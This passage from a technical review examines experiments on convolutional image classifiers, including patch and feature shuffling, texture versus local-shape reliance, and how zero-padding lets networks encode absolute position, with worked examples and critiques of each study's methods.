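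Modern training may have prepared the models for the cuts between patches. The modern ResNet50 and ConvNeXtV2 were both trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentations resembling a test transformation may affect the results. The modern ResNet50's 62% might therefore reflect training on pasted rectangles as well as less reliance on local shape. The control gives mixed evidence, since modern training hardly helped ResNet50 with 8×8 grid lines but helped it considerably with 8×8 shuffling.

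The scoring rule also widens the gap between networks and people. Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes within a category and counted an answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 0.5. A network that gave the right category 45% and every other category less would be marked wrong. When they took the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet50 kept 36.1% of its accuracy on the 6×6 grid, up from 27.6%. ConvNeXtV2 rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human figure of 76.3%. The threshold therefore accounts for most of the gap between people and ConvNeXtV2, though the standard ResNet50 still loses most of its accuracy without it.

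The choice of photographs may also affect the results. Burgert and colleagues selected most of them because a pretrained ResNet50 had classified them with the highest confidence, and added some by hand for airplane, knife and oven, where too few qualified. Photographs that a ResNet50 classifies confidently probably contain several strong cues, so removing one may reduce accuracy less than usual. On all of ImageNet, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 24% under the 6×6 shuffle, compared with 80% and 28% on the selected photographs. The difference may partly come from the finer distinctions among 1,000 classes. The selection may therefore make texture look less important than it is, but it doesn't explain why the 6×6 shuffle reduces accuracy more than the filter.

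### Texture or local shape

Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture by statistics that stay the same across a region. By this definition a picture full of bottles is a bottle texture, even though every bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues reserve "texture" for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would look biased towards texture in the cue-conflict test and reliant on local shape in the shuffling test.

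The same ambiguity affects BagNets. The 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* describes them as networks that cannot encode shape. They cannot encode the shape of a whole animal, but Brendel and Bethge found that their BagNets detect flamingos by their beaks and that eyes and legs are important for other animals. A small window can contain shapes of this size, so the success of BagNets is consistent with either account.

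A bias towards texture most directly explains the cue-conflict results, including the effect of training on stylised images. It explains less well why a standard ResNet50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when a filter removes much of the texture, and it doesn't explain how networks handle silhouettes, which have no surface texture. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, describes an experiment with "Frankenstein" silhouettes, which keep most of an object's local contours but distort its overall form. Networks did about as well on these as on whole silhouettes, while people did much worse. This is good evidence that networks rely on local shape, because the result doesn't depend on cutting the image into a grid.

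Reliance on local shape also explains why accuracy falls steeply between 75-pixel and 37-pixel pieces. This account is weakest in its claim about the relative importance of shape and texture. By Burgert and colleagues' scores, the 6×6 shuffle reduced shape to 0.176, while the bilateral filter reduced texture only to 0.521. The shuffle, as the stronger intervention, could cause a larger drop in accuracy even if the network relied equally on both features.

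Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this. They described each image by simple wavelet features, which measure detail at several scales in different parts of the image, and calculated how well these features separate the 16 categories. Their measure J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, and the damage done by a transformation is

1 − J(transformed) / J(original).

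If J falls from 3 to 1.5, for instance, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues then compared two transformations at equal damage. They replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly without cutting it, and used a Gaussian blur to reduce texture. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

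This result weakens the claim that shape matters more than texture, but it doesn't rule out that the networks rely on local shape. Smooth distortion leaves many small parts recognisable, whereas a 6×6 shuffle cuts through them. The blur also damages shape. At one representative setting, it reduced the correlation of brightness gradients to 0.567 of its original value. Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale, using up to 512 components, to the same 800 original images that serve as its reference. This probably exaggerates how separable the original categories are, and it may not affect blurred and distorted images equally. They accept that their conclusions depend on the transformations and features they chose.

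Kim and colleagues avoided both conflicts and suppression by making separate images for each cue. Their shape images show white contours on black, and their texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. They scored each image by the reciprocal of the correct class's rank, so second place counts 1/2, and averaged the scores over images. On this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, where 0.5 means no preference. The cue-conflict images had given 0.77. They regard their result as consistent with that of Burgert and colleagues. The balance depends partly on the categories, however, because Kim and colleagues selected ten for distinctive shapes and ten for distinctive textures.

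They also tested Burgert and colleagues' benchmark on ResNet-50 networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape, but it didn't show the expected shift towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for patch shuffling and rotation. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had accuracy curves similar to an ordinary network's, although such training raises the shape score on cue-conflict images. A network can therefore learn to follow shape when cues conflict without relying more on contours that run from one patch to the next.

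## Shuffling features inside the network

Shuffling image patches cuts contours and creates false edges. Researchers can avoid this by passing the intact image through the first layers and then shuffling the feature maps these layers produce. The later layers receive the same features, but in the wrong places.

Two experiments of this kind led to conclusions that seem to conflict. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, concluded that the later layers of a convolutional network can work without spatial information. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, concluded that these networks can use relations between fairly distant features, and do so when the images require it.

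### Separate and joint shuffling

A layer has one value from every feature map at each position of its grid, and these values form that position's feature vector. Farahat and colleagues moved whole vectors by applying the same permutation to every map, which is called a joint shuffle. Fan and colleagues used a separate shuffle, drawing a different permutation for each map, which scatters the values of one vector over different positions.

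Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps. Map A responds to curves and map B to red. The image contains one red curve at the top left and another at the bottom right. In the table, a slash separates each map's top row from its bottom row.

| | Map A (curve) | Map B (red) | Positions with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 0 / 0 1 | 1 0 / 0 1 | 2 |
| Joint shuffle | 1 1 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 0 0 | 2 |
| Separate shuffle | 1 1 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 0 1 | 1 |

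A one-by-one filter in the next layer could compute max(a + b − 1, 0), which is 1 where a curve is red and 0 elsewhere. Its average over the intact grid is 0.5. A joint shuffle can't change this average, because the filter processes one vector at a time. A separate shuffle puts red on both curves with probability 1/6, on one curve with probability 2/3, and on neither with probability 1/6, so the expected average falls to 0.25.

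This filter ignores how the curves are arranged, but separate shuffling still disrupts it. If accuracy falls under a separate shuffle, the network may have lost the arrangement of the features, which features occurred together, or both. Global average pooling has the same ambiguity. It gives 0.5 for each map in all three rows of the table, so it also discards which curves were red.

### An early test with a linear classifier

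Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) already used a joint shuffle, with a fresh permutation for each image, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fed its feature maps to linear classifiers for the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has about 5,000 training images. For comparison, they replaced each feature map with its largest value, which discards position entirely. The table gives the mean average precision (in per cent), a measure of how well the classifiers rank images that contain an object above images that don't.

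| Layer | Intact | Joint shuffle | Largest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

The shuffle removed 40% of the score at the first layer and 9% at the fifth. By the last convolutional layer, a readout can recover most of the class information without using the features' original positions.

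The shuffle probably exaggerates how much the arrangement contributes, since keeping only the largest value in each map gave better results at every layer. The fifth layer has 256 maps on a 6×6 grid, so the classifier for each class has 9,216 weights. After a fresh shuffle, the 36 positions in a map are interchangeable, and differences between their weights can only fit noise. With one value per map, the classifier needs only 256 weights. A linear classifier can't respond specifically to two features at the same position, so shuffling each map separately would probably have given similar results.

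Keeping only the largest values of the fifth layer hurt object detection much more than classification. Accuracy on ImageNet classification fell from 43.2% to 41.5%. The score for object detection, where the system also has to find the object, fell from 47.6% to 25.4%.

### Shuffling at test and in training

Fan and colleagues shuffled features inside the network during training, not just before a readout. They mainly used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, and CIFAR100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They shuffled each feature map separately before each of the last four convolutions, about 30% of the total. They drew new permutations at every pass so the network could not learn to undo them. Images in the same batch shared the permutations, which made no difference in their trials.

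As a comparison, they shuffled the order of the channels (the feature maps). This leaves every value at its spatial position but removes the information about which filter produced it. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where chance is 1%.

| Training | Test | Positions shuffled | Channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 74.10 | 74.10 |
| Intact | Shuffled | 23.49 | 1.04 |
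| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07 | 67.56 |
| Shuffled | Intact | 73.74 | 67.80 |

The results for shuffled positions show that a network can use information it doesn't need. The ordinary network loses 50.6 points when the shuffle first appears at test time, so it was using something in those four layers that the shuffle destroys. Its accuracy falls to 23.49%, slightly below the 25.61% of a perceptron with one hidden layer. But a network trained with the shuffle does as well as the ordinary network does without it. The gap is 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 test images.

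It would be wrong to conclude from the test-time result alone that the late layers depend heavily on spatial information, or from the retraining result alone that they ignore it. During training, the layers before the shuffle can adapt to it, for example by combining the parts of an object before their positions are lost. Fan and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but it would explain the retrained network's accuracy, since only those layers still had the spatial arrangement.

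The ordinary network's drop also reflects more than its use of arrangement. The shuffle separates features that occurred together and produces combinations that the late layers never received in training. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling channels separately makes it hard to learn how they relate at a given location.

They conclude from the table that channel order matters much more than position order. The numbers support this for VGG-16 on small images, but the comparison is uneven. In a standard VGG-16, each of the last four convolutions receives 512 feature maps, which on images of this size have only 4 or 16 positions each, so shuffling the channels can disrupt much more than shuffling the positions. A network trained with shuffled channels still reached 67.56%, which is perhaps more surprising. The shuffling removed the information about which filter produced each map, so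 the late layers probably had to rely on the spatial patterns within the maps.

### Moving the shuffle towards the input

Fan and colleagues then extended the shuffle to more layers, training a new network each time. The table lists their CIFAR100 accuracies alongside map sizes and receptive fields derived from the standard VGG-16 design, which halves the map width after layers 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13. The receptive fields are for the features entering the first shuffle.

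| Layers shuffled | Largest map shuffled | Receptive field (pixels) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.10 |
| Last 4 | 4×4 | 76 | 74.07 |
| Last 7 | 8×8 | 32 | 71.44 |
| Last 10 | 16×16 | 10 | 57.05 |

When the last seven layers are shuffled, the features entering the first shuffle can already depend on a region as wide as the whole photograph. Many can therefore respond to how the parts of an object are arranged, so little is lost when their own positions are mixed up. When ten layers are shuffled, the features entering the first shuffle depend on regions only 10 pixels wide, and accuracy is 17 points lower than in the intact network. Shuffling the channels of the same ten layers lowers accuracy to 4.84%.

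Shuffling a single layer had almost the same effect as shuffling that layer and all later ones, as expected, because later layers can't restore positions that a fresh permutation has erased. Fan and colleagues therefore shuffled only one layer in their next experiment, in which they moved features only within small squares of the feature map. In early layers, accuracy fell quickly as the squares grew, but in late layers their size made little difference.

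With the entire map shuffled at the first layer, VGG-16 still reached 16.02% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 40.76%. For VGG-16, this shuffles the red, green and blue values of the photograph separately, leaving only the distribution of brightness in each colour. VGG-16's accuracy was still 16 times the chance level, so these three distributions contain considerable information about the class.

Fan and colleagues also describe the ResNet-50 result as a shuffle of the input image, but this may be inaccurate. They count ResNet-50's layers in modules of several convolutions, and an initial three-by-three convolution comes before the first module. If the shuffle happened inside that module, it moved features that already described small patches, which would help explain why ResNet-50 did so much better than VGG-16. The same doubt applies to their finding that ResNet-50 loses only 4.0 points when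 the shuffle stays within 4×4 squares.

Another kind of evidence also suggests that trained networks discard spatial detail across their layers. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* measures how sensitive a network's features are to small, smooth deformations of the image. This sensitivity decreases from layer to layer in trained networks but not in untrained ones, and networks that lose more of it tend to perform better.

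### Pooling early, and larger images

Random shuffling makes a network's output vary from pass to pass, so evaluating the network requires averaging several passes. Fan and colleagues therefore also tried a deterministic alternative. They applied global average pooling at an intermediate layer, which reduces each feature map to one number, and replaced all the later convolutions with fully connected layers.

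This had much the same effect as shuffling. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, one such VGG-16 reached 46.05% accuracy with 29.3 million parameters, compared with 46.59% and 37.7 million for the original. Across both networks and both small-image datasets, removing spatial information from roughly the last half of the layers lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 7 points, and removing it from about 80% of the layers lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 20.2 points.

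The results for full-size ImageNet photographs are much more limited. Fan and colleagues report the accuracies, in per cent, of the best modified models. The numbers in brackets are how many convolutional layers (VGG-16) or modules (ResNets) they modified, calculated from the percentages they give.

| Network | Intact | Shuffled | Pooled early |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.96 | 73.51 (1 of 13) | 72.55 (1 of 13) |
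| ResNet-50 | 75.47 | 74.68 (1 of 16) | 74.57 (1 of 16) |
| ResNet-152 | 77.66 | 76.64 (1 of 50) | 76.93 (5 of 50) |

In five of the six cases, the change affects a single layer or module at the end of the network. Ordinary ResNets apply global average pooling right after their last module, so the shuffle removes little that they would have kept. The result for ResNet-152 with early pooling is the most informative, because the last map before pooling is 14×14 and the network still loses only 0.7 points. However, the table does not show that half of a network's layers could work without spatial information on photographs of this size.

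### Finding objects after a shuffle

Fan and colleagues also trained an object detector on PASCAL VOC. It consists of a ResNet-50 followed by a few more convolutions, which predict boxes and class names. Shuffling the last layer of the ResNet-50 during both training and testing lowered the mean average precision from 50% to 34%.

An analysis of the errors shows that the shuffle impaired localisation but not recognition. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The proportion of correct detections fell from 59.1% to 45.3%, while the proportion with the right class but a badly placed box rose from 14.2% to 28.4%. The total proportion with the right class therefore barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.7%. In the example images, the shuffled detector had most trouble with small objects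 and often drew several boxes around a single one.

It is odd that the shuffled detector could place boxes at all, because a fresh, separate shuffle erases where in the grid a feature occurred. The network may have learned to signal position by which channels respond, such as one for horses on the left and another for horses on the right. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, report that absolute position can survive global average pooling in this way. If so, shuffling and early pooling do not completely remove spatial information, contrary to what Fan and colleagues say. They remove the layout of the maps, but a network trained under these conditions can store some of the same information elsewhere.

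### A frozen network with small windows

Farahat and colleagues prevented this kind of adaptation by training their network in two stages. They first trained a base network whose receptive field they could limit, using the same method as Brendel and Bethge's BagNets. The receptive field was 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, and the images were 224 by 224 pixels. They then removed the pooling and classification layers, froze the remaining weights, and trained a second convolutional network on the frozen feature maps. This follow-up network has three-by-three filters and can combine features from the entire image. The joint shuffle takes place between the two networks.

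Because the base network is frozen, it can't learn to combine distant parts before the shuffle. Each feature has an 11-pixel receptive field, so it describes at most a short piece of contour or a spot of texture. Only the follow-up network can relate it to another feature on the far side of the object. The maps are also much larger than those in Fan's experiments. The base network's strides imply a 28×28 grid, or 784 positions.

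The researchers used ImageNet and two other image collections, Sketchy and Animals. Sketchy has 75,471 human-made black-and-white drawings in 125 classes, with contours but no surface texture. Animals has 37,322 colour photographs in 50 classes.

Even without a follow-up network, a wider field raised the base network's accuracy on both Sketchy and Animals, but much more on Sketchy. Networks with wider fields also have more weights, so Farahat and colleagues built an 11-pixel network with as many parameters as the 227-pixel one. It did only slightly better than the ordinary 11-pixel network and, on sketches, worse than an ordinary 15-pixel network. This shows that the wider field itself helps, but not that the network uses arrangement. A network with wide fields could simply collect more evidence within each window and add it up.

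### Five conditions

Farahat and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing five versions of the follow-up experiment. They report accuracies as curves, so the table gives the direction and rough size of each change. Gains are relative to the base network alone, and losses are relative to the follow-up network with intact features.

| Follow-up network | Sketchy | Animals | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
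| Three-by-three filters, intact features | Large gain with small fields | Small gain | Small gain |
| One-by-one filters, intact features | Slight gain | Slight gain | Slight gain |
| Three-by-three filters, fixed joint shuffle in training | Smaller gain, with 11 and 23 pixels | No gain | No gain |
| Global joint shuffle at test only | Very large loss | Fairly small loss | Intermediate loss |
| Local joint shuffle at test only | Much smaller loss than global | Much smaller loss than global | Much smaller loss than global |

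The version with one-by-one filters tests whether the extra depth explains the gain. It adds layers but never combines different positions, and its slight gain shows that depth alone contributes little. A joint shuffle cannot change this network's output, because the network processes each vector separately and then averages over all positions, as the filter for red curves did. Its accuracy therefore shows what a follow-up network can get from the vectors without their arrangement.

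However, three-by-three filters have more weights than one-by-one filters, which could explain part of their advantage. Training with a fixed shuffle rules this out. The follow-up network has the same architecture and number of weights as it does with intact features, but neighbouring vectors now come from unrelated parts of the image. Most of its advantage disappeared. On ImageNet and Animals it did no better than the base network, much as Ivan's convolutional layers stopped helping once he permuted the pixels.

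This is a "needed" finding about the follow-up network, not the system as a whole. A fixed permutation keeps all the information, as it does with pixels, so the result shows only that a convolutional follow-up network cannot gain from combining neighbouring vectors unless they come from neighbouring places.

Shuffling features only at test time shows what the trained follow-up network uses. Performance dropped most on sketches and with small receptive fields, which fits the idea that the follow-up network relates small features to each other when each is uninformative alone. The difference between sketches and photographs does not fully explain the drops, since performance fell more on ImageNet than on Animals, and both consist of photographs.

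The smaller loss with wide fields results partly from the design of the test. Neighbouring vectors come from windows 8 pixels apart. With a field of 47 pixels, adjacent windows share 39 columns, so many vectors describe nearly the same part of the image. With a field of 227 pixels, a window can cover the whole image. Exchanging two vectors from heavily overlapping windows changes less than exchanging two that describe separate 11-pixel patches.

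The local shuffle moves vectors only among neighbouring positions. Farahat and colleagues take the much smaller loss as evidence that the global shuffle does its damage by destroying the overall arrangement, not through side effects of shuffling. This control helps but is not conclusive, because a local shuffle usually replaces a vector with a similar one, especially when the windows overlap, and so also produces fewer unfamiliar combinations than a global shuffle. Shuffling during training gives stronger evidence, because the follow-up network could adapt to the shuffled features.

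### The scrambling ratio

The averages conceal large differences between classes. For each class, Farahat and colleagues calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of the class's images that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. The scrambling ratio is

F1 with a global shuffle at test / F1 with intact features.

If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, for example, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that recognizing the class hardly depends on the arrangement of the base network's features. The researchers included only classes with an F1 score above 0.75 before the shuffle, because a ratio between two low scores would mean little.

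With the 11-pixel base network, the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on Animals. On ImageNet, the classes least affected by the shuffle included rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, and the most affected included water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. Zebra also stood out in Burgert and colleagues' experiments, which used a quite different intervention, as a class that depends unusually little on local shape.

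The range may be wider on ImageNet partly because it has more classes, not only because its images are more varied. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 20 times as many as Animals, and the highest and lowest values in a larger group tend to be further apart. A network also has more wrong classes to choose from when its evidence weakens. Calculating the ratios for random sets of 50 ImageNet classes, with a new follow-up network for each set, would show how much of the difference remains when the number of classes is equal.

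Farahat and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts anything beyond the shuffle itself by comparing the 20 ImageNet classes with the lowest ratios to the 20 with the highest. The low-ratio classes gained more both from widening the base network's field and from adding a follow-up network. Adding the follow-up network produced a significant improvement for low-ratio classes with every field from 11 to 95 pixels, but for high-ratio classes only with 11 and 23 pixels. These results are good support for the ratio because widening the field involves no shuffling and so can't produce shuffling artefacts.

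They also compared how the networks represent images. For each pair of images, they measured how much a layer's responses differed, then checked how well the pattern of differences in a network with a small field matched the pattern in the 227-pixel network. The match was worst for sketches, and within ImageNet it was worse for classes with low ratios. The 11-pixel network responded similarly to jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, three kinds of bird with similar colours and local features. Adding a follow-up network improved the match most for sketches.

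### The smallest patch that is enough

To find out how much of an image the networks need, Farahat and colleagues adapted a procedure from research on human vision. They start with an image that the network classifies correctly and cut four overlapping crops from it, one from each corner, each three quarters as wide and high as the original. They enlarge each crop to 224 by 224 pixels and run the network on it. If the network still classifies a crop correctly, they divide that crop in the same way, stopping when the network classifies none of the four smaller crops correctly. After four rounds, a crop covers about 71 by 71 pixels of the original, or 10% of its area.

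Networks with smaller fields needed larger patches, contrary to what one might expect. The 227-pixel network could recognise a zebra from its face or a piece of its stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed more of the picture. The difference was greatest for sketches. Adding a follow-up network reduced the difference only when its features were intact, not shuffled.

Farahat and colleagues attribute this to the reliability of the features. A short line occurs in drawings of almost everything, so a network that detects only short lines has to find many of them, while one that can combine lines into an ear or a wheel needs only one or two such parts. Comparing intact and shuffled follow-up networks supports this explanation, because the two have the same architecture and differ only in whether they can combine neighbouring features correctly.

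Enlarging the crops may exaggerate the effect, however. After four rounds, every detail is about three times as large, so an 11-pixel window covers only 3.5 pixels of the original image. The 227-pixel network's field still covers the whole crop. Networks with small fields therefore have to recognise finer details as the crops shrink, and they also have less of the object to work with.

The procedure also records the smallest successful crop from sometimes hundreds of attempts, so a lucky guess counts as a success. This happened with Animals, where many images seemed recognisable even after ten rounds, when a crop covers about 13 by 13 pixels. Farahat and colleagues explain that these images belonged to the classes that the networks usually choose when they can't identify anything. Testing how often the network gives the same answer for crops from images of other classes would provide a null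 condition and expose such cases.

### How far the arrangement matters

On sketches, widening the base network's field beyond 47 by 47 pixels, or 4.4% of the image, made little further difference to performance. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, such as the parts of an object, but do not represent its global shape. They suggest that intermediate features are the best compromise because a tiny feature occurs in too many classes, while a very large one, such as the complete outline of a horse in one pose, is missing from most pictures of horses.

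This is a plausible account of what classification mostly requires, but it is less convincing as a claim that networks never use larger features. If accuracy stops rising at 47 pixels, larger features add little to smaller ones, but a network with a wider field could still use both. Some ImageNet classes also seem to benefit from relations between distant parts of the image. On the 20 classes with the lowest scrambling ratios, the 227-pixel network did significantly better than the 95-pixel network, whose windows already cover 18% of the image. It did not do significantly better on the 20 classes with the highest ratios.

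### Reconciling the two experiments

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing tests of what a network needs, in which it trains with shuffled features, with tests of what it uses, in which the features are shuffled only after training. Both groups found that a network trained on intact features does worse when they are shuffled only at test. Fan's main conclusion rests on networks that trained with the shuffle. The comparable result in Farahat's study comes from the follow-up network, which trained with a fixed shuffle. On photographs, the shuffle could do little harm to that network because even intact features had given only a small gain. The only clear difference between the two studies is on sketches, which Fan and colleagues did not test.

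The type of shuffle can't explain why shuffling hardly reduced the accuracy of Fan's networks. A separate shuffle destroys everything that a joint shuffle destroys, and also the information about which features occurred together. A fresh permutation is also harder for a network to handle than a fixed one. Fan's networks therefore lost more information at the shuffled layers than the networks in Farahat's follow-up did.

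A better explanation is how much processing the network had done before the shuffle. In Fan's VGG-16, the features entering the last four or seven layers can depend on most or all of a 32-pixel photograph, and the earlier layers trained with the shuffle in place. Farahat's smallest field covers a twentieth of the image's width, and the base network could not adapt to the shuffle. Accuracy in Fan's network also depended on the receptive field, falling by 17 points once the shuffle reached features with a 10-pixel field, even though the whole network had trained with the shuffle.

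The effect of shuffling also depends on the size of the feature maps. A 2×2 map has only 24 possible arrangements, and a random permutation leaves one of the four values in place on average. A padded 3×3 filter also covers all four positions wherever it is centred, so the values stay within the same filter window after shuffling. On Farahat's 28×28 grid, a random permutation leaves an average of one value in 784 in place, and former neighbours usually end up far apart.

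Small maps can explain why Fan's networks did not need the late arrangement, but not why shuffling it at test time lowered accuracy by 50.6 points. Either the ordinary network uses even these few positions, or most of the drop comes from separating features that normally occur together. A joint shuffle of the same layers at test time would distinguish between the two. If accuracy stayed close to 74%, the late layers would depend mainly on which features occur together and hardly at all on where they occur.

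## Reading position out of a network

Fan and colleagues' object detector could still place boxes after a shuffle had erased where in the grid each feature occurred, so it may have stored absolute position in some other form. Absolute position is a feature's distance from the edges of the picture, as opposed to which features lie next to it. A convolution seems unable to supply this, because it gives the same output for the same patch wherever it lies.

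In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether a readout can recover absolute position from ordinary image classifiers. They call their method a randomization test, following Zhang and colleagues' work with random labels, and offer it as an alternative to visualising features.

### A frozen network and a fixed target

The researchers took VGG16 and ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet, removed the final pooling and classification layers, and froze the remaining weights. They resized the feature maps from each network's five blocks to 28×28, stacked them, and fed the stack to a readout. In most experiments, the readout was a single 3×3 convolution without padding, which produced one output map.

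The readout has to produce the same pattern for every image. One pattern is a horizontal ramp that rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and another is a vertical ramp that does the same from top to bottom. A third is a Gaussian bump that peaks in the centre, and two more are repeated stripes. Islam and colleagues trained the readouts on 10,533 photographs from DUT-S and tested them on PASCAL-S, two datasets used in research on detecting the most conspicuous object in a picture.

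If the output at pixel i is xᵢ and the target is yᵢ, training minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The researchers report the mean absolute error and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Suppose a ramp has four columns with targets 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the readout gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two columns are in the wrong order, so each is off by one rank. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1 + 1)/(4 × 15) = 0.8, and the mean absolute error is 0.15. Outputs of 0.49, 0.495, 0.505 and 0.51 would have a perfect rank correlation, but their mean absolute error of 0.33 is hardly better than guessing 0.5 for every column.

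Using a convolution as the readout is important because a fully connected readout could give the feature maps zero weight and learn a separate constant for each position, which would reproduce the ramp perfectly from any network. An unpadded convolution applies the same weights and constant everywhere, so its output can differ between two places only if its input does.

### Photographs, blank images and stripes

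The table gives the rank correlations on photographs. In the first column, the readout received the pixels directly instead of a network's feature maps.

| Target | Readout alone | VGG16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal ramp | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| Vertical ramp | 0.131 | 0.816 | 0.951 |
| Gaussian | −0.001 | 0.814 | 0.936 |
| Horizontal stripes | −0.001 | 0.405 | 0.534 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.520 |

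For the horizontal ramp, the mean absolute error was 0.251 for the readout alone, 0.149 with VGG16 and 0.084 with ResNet-152. A constant guess of 0.5 also gives 0.251. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the target rises in 223 equal steps, and its average distance from 0.5 is 224/(4 × 223) = 0.251. Predicting the mean minimizes squared error when the input is uninformative, so the readout alone apparently learned only the ramp's average.

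Its correlation of 0.131 for the vertical ramp probably comes from the content of the photographs. Skies tend to be at the top and brighter than the ground, so brightness alone gives a weak clue to height.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readout alone. A 3×3 readout has 13,248 weights when applied to the 1,472 feature maps from VGG16's five blocks, but only 27 when applied to the three colour channels. The difference in weights can't explain the results on blank images, though. On a plain white image, the readout alone had a correlation of 0, as any unpadded convolution must, however many weights it has. The correlation was 0.873 with VGG16 and 0.994 with ResNet-152, so their feature maps must vary from place to place even when the image is uniform.

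Larger readouts recovered more position information from VGG16. The correlation for the horizontal ramp rose from 0.542 with a 1×1 filter to 0.742 with 3×3 and 0.828 with 7×7, and three layers of 3×3 filters reached 0.830. Without VGG16, the correlation stayed at or below 0.06 for all these readouts.

The stripes were harder to recover, plausibly because a weighted sum of features that change steadily from the border inwards can easily form a ramp, but not a pattern that rises and falls several times. Islam and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to a lack of correlation between the stripes and absolute position. That explanation is weaker, because the stripes depend on position as completely as the ramp does.

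For horizontal stripes, the readout alone had an error of 0.712 with a 3×3 filter and 0.628 with a 1×1 filter. The lower figure is a fairer baseline for VGG16's 0.556, and it halves the apparent improvement. Errors for stripes and ramps are not comparable, because the stripes must use a wider scale. If their targets lay between 0 and 1, a constant guess of 0.5 would have an average error of at most 0.5, which is below all three of these figures.

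### How zero-padding carries position inwards

A filter averages each pixel in a row with its two neighbours. The row has nine white pixels, each with the value 1, and zero-padding puts a 0 beyond each end. The first output is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, while every output away from the ends is 1. The next layer pads this row with new zeros and averages again. Its first output is (0 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.56, and its second is (0.67 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.89. The table shows the left half of the row through four layers, and the right half is its mirror image.

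| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each layer carries the effect of the border one place further. After four layers, the value at each place shows how far that place is from the nearest end. Without padding, every value would still be 1.

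Unlike this symmetrical filter, a lopsided one can distinguish left from right. If the filter averages each value with its left neighbour only, three layers turn the row into 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 and then 1 to the right end. Subtracting the mirror image of this row gives values that rise from left to right, with a flat stretch in the middle. A readout could turn these values into a rough ramp.

Pooling makes the effect spread faster because one step on a coarser grid covers more of the image. The next table shows how many columns the border can influence in VGG16, calculated from its standard design, and the correlations Islam and colleagues measured when the readout received only one block.

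| Block | Grid width | Columns influenced from each side | Share of width (%) | Ramp | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 2 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 112 | 3 | 5 | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 56 | 5 | 18 | 0.472 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 43 | 0.610 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 86 | 0.657 | 0.693 |

The researchers read the rising correlations as a sign that the deepest layers, which represent whole objects, encode position most strongly. They point out that the fifth block does better than the fourth even though both have 512 feature maps. But the spread of the border effect, which doesn't depend on what the network learned, predicts the same order.

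How far the border effect spreads may also explain why ResNet-152 does better than VGG16. One stage of ResNet-152 has 36 modules in a row on a 14×14 grid, each with a padded 3×3 filter. The border effect can therefore cross the whole grid more than twice there, whereas in VGG16 it never reaches the two middle columns.

### Removing the padding

To test whether the position signal comes from padding, Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG16 and, separately, added padding to the readout alone. They left out ResNet-152 because its shortcuts require maps of matching size. The table gives the rank correlations on photographs.

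| Version | Horizontal ramp | Gaussian | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout alone, no padding | 0.012 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Readout alone, one row of zeros | 0.274 | 0.205 | 0.148 |
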